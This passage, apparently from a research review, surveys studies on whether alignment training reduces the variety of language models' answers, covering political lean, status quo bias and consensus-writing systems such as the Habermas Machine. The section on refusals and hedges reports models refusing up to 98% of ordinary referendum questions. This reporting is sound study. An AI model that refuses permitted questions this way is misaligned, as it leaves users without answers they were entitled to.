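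By switching off the reasoning, the researchers also tested whether the format itself makes answers alike. They gave Think an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once. On most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before. On PRISM, for example, the distance in meaning went from 0.091 to 0.102. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training builds the loss of variety into the model's weights and that changes at the time of use can't undo it on their own. That goes further than their evidence, since they tried only one such change, and on the three summarization tasks that change roughly doubled the distance. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323. This extra variety may be of little use, though, because summaries of news articles became far worse without the reasoning.

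### Different models, same answer

Earlier studies had reported such losses. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) reported that alignment training reduces models' conceptual diversity.

Users who switch to another company's model for a different answer may not get one either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported strong similarity in open-ended responses, both within single models and between models of many families and sizes. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared 27 models with a basic web search. The models' output was less diverse than the search results, according to a summary by Karouzos and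 colleagues.

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) measured agreement between models using 31 very short prompts, such as "Name a tree", and sampled each model four times per prompt. Oak made up 94% of the trees named. Even "Pick a word", which allows almost any answer, produced "serendipity" 41% of the time. The main measure is surprisal, which is high when a model's answers are rare among the other 43 models' answers.

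Parikh then asked for the answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. "Serendipity" rose to 64% of the answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most distinctive models in ordinary chat, dropped from 2.63 to 1.32 bits.

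The models' answers became more alike, but each model repeated itself only slightly more than before, with the number of different answers per sample falling from 0.42 to 0.39. An average can also hide changes in which answer a model prefers. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean when asked for a colour in chat, but always did in JSON.

This comparison doesn't involve base models, so it can't show how much variety training removed, but it does bear on the cause. The weights, and whatever human preferences shaped them, are the same in both conditions, yet changing the requested format was enough to make the models agree more. Requests for XML had a similar effect, requests for the data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets made the models agree slightly less. Parikh suspects that much of the pattern comes from training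 models to use software tools, which involves a lot of JSON.

### Compared with people

A base model isn't necessarily the right standard. It may be more varied than people are, or varied in useless ways. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with human populations instead. They use the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

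$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

For the imagined survey on income inequality, the sum of squared shares is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.375. For the policy that answers A 99% of the time, it is 0.98. Dividing the policy's sum by the population's gives a ratio of 2.6, which means the policy has less than half as many effective choices as the population. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the population.

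Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on questions from three large opinion surveys. In each prompt, they described a demographic group and asked for one member's answer. The typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B.

On programming tasks, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. The researchers compared the programs' structures because two complete programs are almost never identical. The human solutions had passed a judging system, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may consist of mistakes.

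The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the survey respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. Small amounts of data could initially move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started close to the human level, rose to 2.2 on the US General Social Survey before it recovered. On the programming tasks, fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level, two from above and two from below.

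They also prove that the collision probabilities of a target population p and a model q differ by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), with natural logarithms. A model that predicts people's answers almost perfectly must therefore have almost the right variety. But a model can have the right variety and still predict the answers badly. If we swapped the shares for A and D in the inequality survey, the collision probability would stay the same, but most of the answers would recommend lower taxes on the wealthy.

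These results count against the simplest version of the claim that combining people's answers makes models bland. The fine-tuning data combine answers from thousands of people who disagree, and training on this data made three of these four models more varied. A model that learns to predict each person's answer reproduces the split within the group, as a linear pool does. If combining answers does narrow a model, the cause must be the method of combining them.

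### One-sided training

Training a model on consistent preferences can show whether it narrows when there is no disagreement to combine. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The researchers used 1,417 questions for training and the other 1,536 for testing. Each question has two reasonable options, representing opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, always labelling the option at that end as correct.

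Before training, Llama-3.1 preferred the side it would be trained toward on half of the test questions, averaged over two copies trained toward opposite sides. After three passes through the data with supervised fine-tuning, it preferred that side on all of them. It also preferred that side on 99% of questions about work and family, which the training data left out. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the shift extended to answers in the model's own words. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, the average answer moved from 4.0 to 6.1.

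One-sided labels predictably produced one-sided answers. More importantly, training reduced steerability, or how well a model takes up a stated perspective when asked to. Before training, the Llama model could follow instructions to choose either side on 88% of the questions. After training, it could do this on only 0.9%, because it chose the trained side whatever the instruction. The loss was much smaller in free text. When the model was asked to argue for the opposite side, its score for following the instruction fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a similar seven-point scale, so on average it still argued for the side requested.

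The researchers then added disagreement by flipping the preference labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions. They fitted reward models to this data and used RLHF to train Llama-3.1 on the reward models' scores. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so the values here are converted.) The table shows how often the model preferred the trained side.

| β | No labels flipped | 25% flipped | 45% flipped |
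|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

Under a weak KL penalty, flipping 25% of the labels made no real difference to the shift, while flipping 45% reduced it. This fits the earlier calculation that disagreement narrows the gap between scores. With 25% flipped, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With 45% flipped, the typical gap between the two options' scores was 0.01 or less, and which option scored higher was close to chance.

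The 70% in the table is the share of questions on which the trained side was more probable, not how often the model gives the majority's answer. At β = 0.001, a score gap of just 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At the exact optimum, the model could therefore give the same answer to each question almost every time, while favoring different sides on different questions.

The experiment is a limited model of real disagreement. Each question had only one label, so the reward model never received conflicting votes on the same question. Each setting had one training run. After RLHF, the models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters on average, and the comparison ignores the rest. Even so, the unanimous condition shows that a model can collapse onto one side even when the people who supply the labels all agree.

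### Can't or won't?

When the trained model does not take the other side as instructed, it may recognize which answer fits the instruction but not choose it, or it may not recognize which answer fits. To test which, Dierking and colleagues described one side's outlook and asked the model which of the two options expressed it. Llama's success rate on both sides of a question fell from 76% to 11% during fine-tuning. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

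The researchers then trained the collapsed models on the recognition questions alone. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, but the models still preferred the trained side on 90% of questions when given no instruction. Having a narrow default is therefore a separate problem from being unable to leave it, and a developer can fix the inability without changing the default. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

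A smaller test weakens the case for a link between steerability and recognition. Training Llama towards one voter group's majority position on political survey questions lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Failure to recognize the other side's answer therefore can't fully explain the drop in steerability in this test.

### Setting the mix of views directly

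For the narrow default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. If p(s) is the share of responses that ordinary tuning would give to view s, q(s) is the target and κ is the weight on the new penalty, then the best policy gives view s a share of

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

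This is a logarithmic pool of the tuned policy and the target. Responses that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that ordinary tuning gave them, so the better-written ones can still be more likely.

The penalty has to be heavy to have much effect, because the tuned policy can be extremely lopsided. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, ordinary tuning gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.9999%. With an 80/20 target and κ = 0.1, the majority's answer still gets 99.95%. Raising κ to 0.9 lowers this to 93%, and raising it to 9.9 lowers it to 82%. The method does prevent complete collapse, since at κ = 0.9 the minority's answer keeps about 5% however small β becomes, whereas under ordinary tuning its share would go to zero.

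In practice, the researchers can't sample enough responses to estimate the mix of views for every prompt, so they use another model to rate each response's position and then match the target mix across all the prompts on a topic. A model could meet this target by always giving one view on one prompt and the opposite view on another, in which case a user who repeated a question would still get the same answer. Dierking and colleagues regard matching across prompts as the more natural goal because they want views to appear in the right proportions across a model's use. In two preliminary tests on a version of Llama 3, the method moved the mix on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another dimension.

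### Narrow teachers and familiar text

Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preference comparisons. In this stage a model learns to imitate examples, so if the examples lack variety, its responses will too. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this is why the Think and Instruct versions differ. Think, whose examples came from two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from more sources. It recovered some of the variety, and by the end of its fine-tuning it had 38% less than the base model.

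That is only a correlation, because the two training routes differ in several other ways. For example, the Instruct data leave out the reasoning and include examples of calling software functions. Retraining a collapsed model might also restore some variety regardless of the number of teachers. Broader data didn't help in the end, because DPO removed another 23 points and Instruct finished slightly below Think. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts from one, two or ten teachers.

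Annotators can also narrow a model's range of responses when their preferences are too similar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that annotators favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct.

A small taste of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a response's fitted reward is its real quality u(y) plus γ times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the tuned policy gives

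$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good and the starting model splits 80 to 20 between them, tuning without the bias toward familiar text doesn't change the split. With γ and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 94 to 6. With β at 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the less familiar answer practically disappears. This can happen even if every annotator has exactly the same taste. A perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't prevent it, because annotators really do prefer familiar text.

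*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt as the remedy. The user asks for several responses with a probability for each, then picks among them, whereas an ordinary request would return only the most typical one. This relies on the difference, mentioned at the start, between the answers a model gives and the distribution it can report. It also suggests that some variety survives training and that the right prompt can bring it out, a more hopeful conclusion than Karouzos and colleagues drew from switching off the reasoning.

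### Changing only how disagreement is handled

None of this rules out a role for pooling. To measure its effect, an experiment would have to use the same annotators, judgements and starting model, change only the rule for combining the judgements, and then sample each resulting model many times.

In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour experiment, standard RLHF kept one colour and the maximal-lottery method kept all three, although both used the same cyclic preferences. The rule for combining preferences can therefore determine by itself whether a model's answers stay varied. But the preferences were artificial and there were only three possible answers.

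Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, used real ones. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. Each response had about three raters, and the raters differed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train a separate version of each of seven models on each. On average, toxicity scores changed as follows, compared with no training:

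| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The amount of data could also explain part of the table. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as reducing each response to one. Keeping only the unanimous cases would leave about 260 responses, which could explain their weak effect even if disagreement didn't matter. The researchers report no correction for these differences in the amount of data in their main comparison. The average rating is a more informative comparison because it also gives one label per response, and it did almost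 as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote did hardly better than relying on a single person.

For the question of blandness, the main limitation is that Ali and colleagues could not measure variety between samples, because they generated text at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. If anything, their results are a reason to keep the different meanings of "bland" separate. Keeping every rater's opinion produced the least toxic models, and may well have produced the least offensive ones too, but that doesn't show whether their answers were more varied.

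*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at the acceptable responses left out when only one is chosen per prompt, without training a model. Each prompt had three responses, and three people from a group of 20 in Malaysia judged whether each response was acceptable. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. The third response in each set was the top choice on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing one target per prompt hides legitimate alternatives, some of which reflect different local or cultural viewpoints.

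Chance could account for the 79%. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, we would expect about 80% of the prompts to have two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% therefore shows that participants were fairly easy to please, but it can't show that each response had its own group of supporters. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that.

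The study shows that several answers are often good enough, and that a training method keeping only the top one discards most of them. A reward model could instead give three equally acceptable responses nearly equal scores, and variety would then depend on β and the starting model's probabilities.

### The share that pooling can explain

For Olmo 3, the figures for each training stage put a rough limit on how much of the loss preference tuning could have caused directly. DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points that Instruct lost, about a third. On the PRISM prompts, it accounts for about 11 of 78 points, a seventh. For Think, DPO removed only 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4.

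Even these figures overstate the role of pooling, because the comparisons came mostly from pairing a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, not from people who disagreed. A GPT model judged some additional pairs for Instruct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards used no annotators either, and on GSM8K that stage alone reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. So the Olmo 3 measurements give no direct evidence that combining human preferences caused any of the loss.

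Pooling could still have contributed indirectly. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples and judged the pairs had been post-trained themselves, and if pooled human preferences had narrowed their output, Olmo 3 would have inherited that narrowness. The stage figures can't isolate this effect because it would appear as a loss of variety during fine-tuning. Pooling's share of the loss could also be higher in models trained directly on large numbers of human comparisons. The theory gives good reason to expect pooling to reduce variety somewhat when the majority is clear and β is small, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

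## Whether answers on contested questions are middling

A model that gives almost the same answer every time may be giving an extreme one. To tell whether its answers are middling, researchers have to compare them with the views of a particular group of people. The answers might fall at the centre of that group's views, or they might match the views of its majority or of one faction.

### Questionnaires and real votes

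An early comparison suggested that models' answers leaned towards one faction's views rather than the middle. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues put questions from US opinion surveys to the models of the time and found that RLHF had shifted the answers towards the views of liberals and people with higher incomes. Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions the models matched least well.

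*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews later studies that found a lean to the left in dozens of models. Some of this work suggests that, on these tests, base models start near the centre and instruction tuning moves them left. Averaging annotators' preferences could cause that shift if the annotators' average lay to the left of the public's, but the resulting answers wouldn't be middling by the public's standard. By contrast, *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues) compared models' answers with the People's Climate Vote 2024, an international survey, and found no significant bias towards particular demographic groups.

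Barmettler's own study used two tests from Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers on 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The four possible answers ran from yes to no, with no neutral option. All 66 models fell in one narrow region to the left of the council's average position. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party do (92.3% against 88.6%).

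Whether that region counts as middling depends on the comparison. The models' average position was closest to two parties near the centre, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. But their answers generally agreed most with those of the Social Democrats and the Greens, on the left, and least with those of the Swiss People's Party, on the right. The comparison group consisted of politicians, whose views may differ from those of voters.

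For the second test, Barmettler gave nine models the official summaries of 48 federal referendums and had them vote yes or no. One model refused almost every question in the main version of the test. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

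Barmettler concludes that the models are progressive in principle and centrist in practice. The evidence that they are centrist in practice is thinner, since it comes from eight models and the two tests used different answer scales. Barmettler's main explanation is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that turns down proposals will side with the centre and right. Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums, and Mistral, which voted yes on 8, fit this explanation very well. The other six voted yes about half the time, so a general aversion to change can't fully explain their shift.

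The models didn't simply follow the majority either. Their votes matched the referendum result between 60% (Grok) and 98% (GPT-5.4) of the time. When the winning side had 55% of the vote or less, two models matched the result 92% of the time, but the other six matched it only 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.4's 98% may partly reflect memory, because its training data probably included news about many of these votes. Barmettler also ran every model at temperature zero, so a model that was almost evenly split would look the same as one that was certain.

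### Speaking for other people

Language models can give far too many middle answers when simulating survey respondents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a survey item on which 38% of real respondents chose the middle category, while the models put 56% to 86% of simulated respondents there.

On another item, the models avoided the neutral option. People often choose a neutral option to say they have no opinion, while a middle category on a scale can express a moderate opinion. So on these two items, the models overstated moderation and understated indifference. A single score for "middling answers" would have combined the two.

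The title of that study points to one reason simulated opinions can bunch up. Suppose 38% of people choose the middle of three categories and 31% choose each of the others. Someone guessing each person's answer, knowing nothing else about them, would be right most often by always guessing the middle. This guess is correct 38% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the real shares is correct only 34% of the time. But always guessing the middle produces a population made up entirely of moderates. A model that predicts individuals as accurately as possible can therefore exaggerate the middle, even if nobody has averaged any preferences.

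*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that six models expressed a narrower range of opinion than the 978 Americans they simulated. On climate questions, training for factual accuracy might contribute to this by making it harder for a model to simulate people who reject the scientific evidence.

These studies test what models predict about other people, which may differ from what they tell a user who asks a question. Their answers can also depend on the user. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with German surveys of environmental attitudes and finds that the models' answers shift towards the ideology a user states. A model that shifts towards each user's views may offend few users without ever giving a centrist answer.

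### Existing plans and new ones

Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026), in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, tested how models treat change by giving six chatbots pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in whether a plan was already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair. In the first version, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

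The researchers used 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They tested each scenario with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1 to 100, both as a new plan and as an existing one, and collected 28,800 responses. The chatbots advised going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. If a chatbot had accepted every plan up to a fixed trade-off and rejected the rest, its limit would have been about 70% for existing plans and 34% for new ones. Some answers didn't follow such a rule, as in the turbine example, where a chatbot rejected a trade-off of 1%.

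The researchers also report that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages alone imply a ratio of about 4.5, but the ratio within particular scenarios can be larger. The pattern was much the same across chatbots, with only 6.2% of the variation depending on which one answered. Two newer models from 2026 showed it too.

The chatbots favor a policy when it is in force and reject the same policy when it isn't, so their caution has no fixed place on a left–right scale and isn't centrism. Their answers still take a position, because keeping a policy is as definite a recommendation as repealing it. But like bland answers, they rarely recommend doing anything new.

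The researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in the chatbots' recipes or home heating advice. Of the recipes suggested, 40% were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. Car advice was more mixed. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway, where sales are very high, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people were already buying them.

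People also tend to favour whatever already exists. In an experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout designed for cycling and walking. Participants rated it lower when told it was planned than when told it was already in place. A model could therefore learn this bias from human writing, without any combining of preferences.

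PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. The models also had a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't show. This bias could complicate the turbine example, where the chatbot in effect answers "no" to both questions, because a habit of saying no would produce the same answers. But that habit can't explain the whole result if the chatbots said "yes" to 70% of the existing plans, as the University of Waterloo describes.

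A preference for small steps would be closer to centrism. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes an earlier study in which four chatbots favored incremental solutions to environmental problems over radical ones. Incremental proposals do lie between inaction and upheaval, but they are probably also what most existing policy documents contain.

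### Refusals and hedges

Refusals have no position on any of these scales, so studies of political opinion often leave them out. How often models refuse depends heavily on how researchers present the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Barmettler excluded, refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when given only a short summary, but 13% when given the full official text, with the arguments for and against. Grok instead refused more often when given the longer versions, 22–27% of the time in German and 50–73% in French, compared with less than 9% in the other conditions.

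Extra context pushed two models in opposite directions, which suggests that a general tendency to avoid controversy did not cause the refusals. The other models also answered nearly all the short German questions, so they could evidently take sides when told to.

Barmettler's refusal rates may overstate evasion. The models had to answer yes or no without elaborating, and Barmettler counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. A model that carefully set out the case for each side would therefore have counted as refusing. Applying a hedging scale like the one in *Clash of Languages* to free-text answers would separate such a reply from a flat refusal.

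The evidence on whether annotators reward hedging is indirect. OpenAI had members of the public rank responses and found that their rankings broadly matched those of a model that applied the company's written rules for behaviour. Under one of those rules, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, so a refusal would score badly. But the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, so some agreement was to be expected. The comparison also didn't isolate hedging, which would require pairs of responses that differ only in whether they include caveats.

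### Averaging views or setting them out

A balanced response can either average the competing positions or report them. Asked how to reduce income inequality, a model might recommend a small rise in the minimum wage combined with a small tax cut, or it might explain the case for each of the main options and leave the choice to the user. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism that help to distinguish these approaches.

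Overton pluralism means setting out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or significant parts of the population would agree with it.

Steerable pluralism means taking up a stated perspective on request, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the chosen population does.

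An even-handed response is Overton-pluralistic only if it includes every reasonable answer. In the imagined survey on income inequality, a response that argued for and against the minimum wage would look balanced but leave out three of the four answers. Whether a response qualifies also depends on how much support a developer requires for an answer to count as reasonable. If the threshold is 15%, a response can leave out lower taxes on the wealthy, which 10% chose, and still be fully Overton-pluralistic.

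The same even-handed answer fails the distributional test because people in the survey pick one option when asked for their opinion, while this model lists all four every time. The default answer doesn't show whether the model is steerable. If a user asks for the best case for lower taxes, a model that is steerable in that respect will make it rather than return to the list of four options.

The averaged answer meets none of the three definitions. It gives only one position, while Overton pluralism requires all of them, and that position may be one that nobody in the population holds.

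Each kind of pluralism has drawbacks. Overton pluralism can create false balance by giving a weak position the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models are not good at this. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of that group. Under distributional pluralism, a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone has to decide which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent.

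Training could also increase one kind of pluralism while reducing another. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may steer models towards Overton pluralism if users prefer responses that cover several views. They also present evidence that standard alignment methods can reduce distributional pluralism. A model that learned to give everyone the same thorough survey of opinion would show both effects.

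### When developers ask for neutrality

Developers also ask for balance outright, which could produce even-handed answers without any averaging. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which gave the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Users could override this default. OpenAI's own sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes, so the default didn't require a hedge on every sensitive question. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* also quotes the principle that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

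In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). Two of them bear directly on blandness. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

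Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage explaining the second value. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, replaces their judgement with its own. It should raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, and help the user to reflect. On a contested question, that favours laying out the considerations over giving a verdict. Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

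Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models leads to similar behaviour, though Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, and wants it to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear. It may openly decline to give its opinion but should avoid being deliberately vague.

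Both companies thus want something close to Overton pluralism and reject evasiveness. Neither asks for an answer halfway between the parties.

Their tests reflect these aims. OpenAI's prompts range from explicit policy questions to everyday social and cultural ones, and include emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that the scoring penalizes a model for expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language or covering an issue one-sidedly. It also objects that OpenAI never defines bias. Anthropic's test pairs prompts from opposite political sides to check whether Claude treats both sides alike. Neither test compares a model's answers with the opinions of a population, so a good score doesn't show that the model is centrist.

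Instructions like these explain well why models give two-sided answers and are reluctant to state an opinion, but they explain less about which positions models take when they have to choose. Neither company asks its models to give left-leaning answers to questionnaires or to prefer existing policies. Barmettler's 66 models also came from developers in five countries, who are unlikely to have given them all the same instructions, yet the models' answers clustered together. Barmettler regards preference tuning as the leading candidate to explain that convergence, but the study didn't vary how any model was trained.

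Tests that compare left with right can also miss an aversion to change. In the referendum experiment, Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so such a test would rate it almost perfectly even-handed.

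## Systems trained to write statements that everyone accepts

Developers have built a few systems specifically to produce agreement. These systems take in the opinions of a particular group and write a consensus statement, which is a text that every member can endorse. In chatbots, agreement among users is at most a side effect, so if seeking agreement removes content, the loss should be easiest to find in these systems.

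### A reward model for each person

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system of this kind at DeepMind. Small groups of people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, given that member's own opinion, and the program chose the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement. An ordinary reward model gives each candidate a single score, but this one scored it separately for each member, which preserved information about disagreement until the program averaged the scores.

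In 41% of the rounds on questions that divided a group, the system produced a statement with which every member at least somewhat agreed. To test whether it was writing platitudes that would please anybody, the researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling those members. They rated the statement's quality about as highly as the members whose opinions the system had used, but rated their agreement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, a gap that platitudes wouldn't produce.

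The researchers also tried choosing the candidate that the least satisfied member would like best. This did not reliably change the average or lowest rating. They suggest that statements chosen by the average already reflect minority views. The 16 candidates also came from one model, so they may have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known system is the successor that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. A typical group has five members, who never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

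1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on earlier group statements that participants had rated as high quality, writes 16 candidates.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
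5. The members rank these statements themselves, and a second election picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which, like the maximal lottery, always picks a statement that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the method rates each chain of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, by its narrowest victory. A then ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest from C to A. Tessler and colleagues wanted a method in which near-identical candidates don't split the vote. If 15 of the 16 candidates were copies of one popular statement, a simple count of first choices could elect the sixteenth.

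Rankings also remove an incentive to exaggerate. The earlier system averaged ratings, so people who exaggerated theirs had more influence. But like other methods based on comparisons, rankings give a weak preference as much weight as a strong one.

### What members preferred and how far they moved

The study involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. These mediators received instructions and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, which is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison didn't include the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length.

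A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the groups judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. They saw no difference in how well the statements included the minority's view. These ratings are the study's most direct evidence on blandness, and they count against the idea that people preferred the machine's statements because they had less content. The ratings don't show how much content the statements lost compared with the opinions that went into them.

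In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, members ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it had not, so the critiques helped, and members weren't just preferring the later statement.

Members' own views also converged. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the gap by 40 points, so the average shift is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, the gap didn't change. In an exploratory analysis, views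 converged similarly in rounds that the human mediators won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

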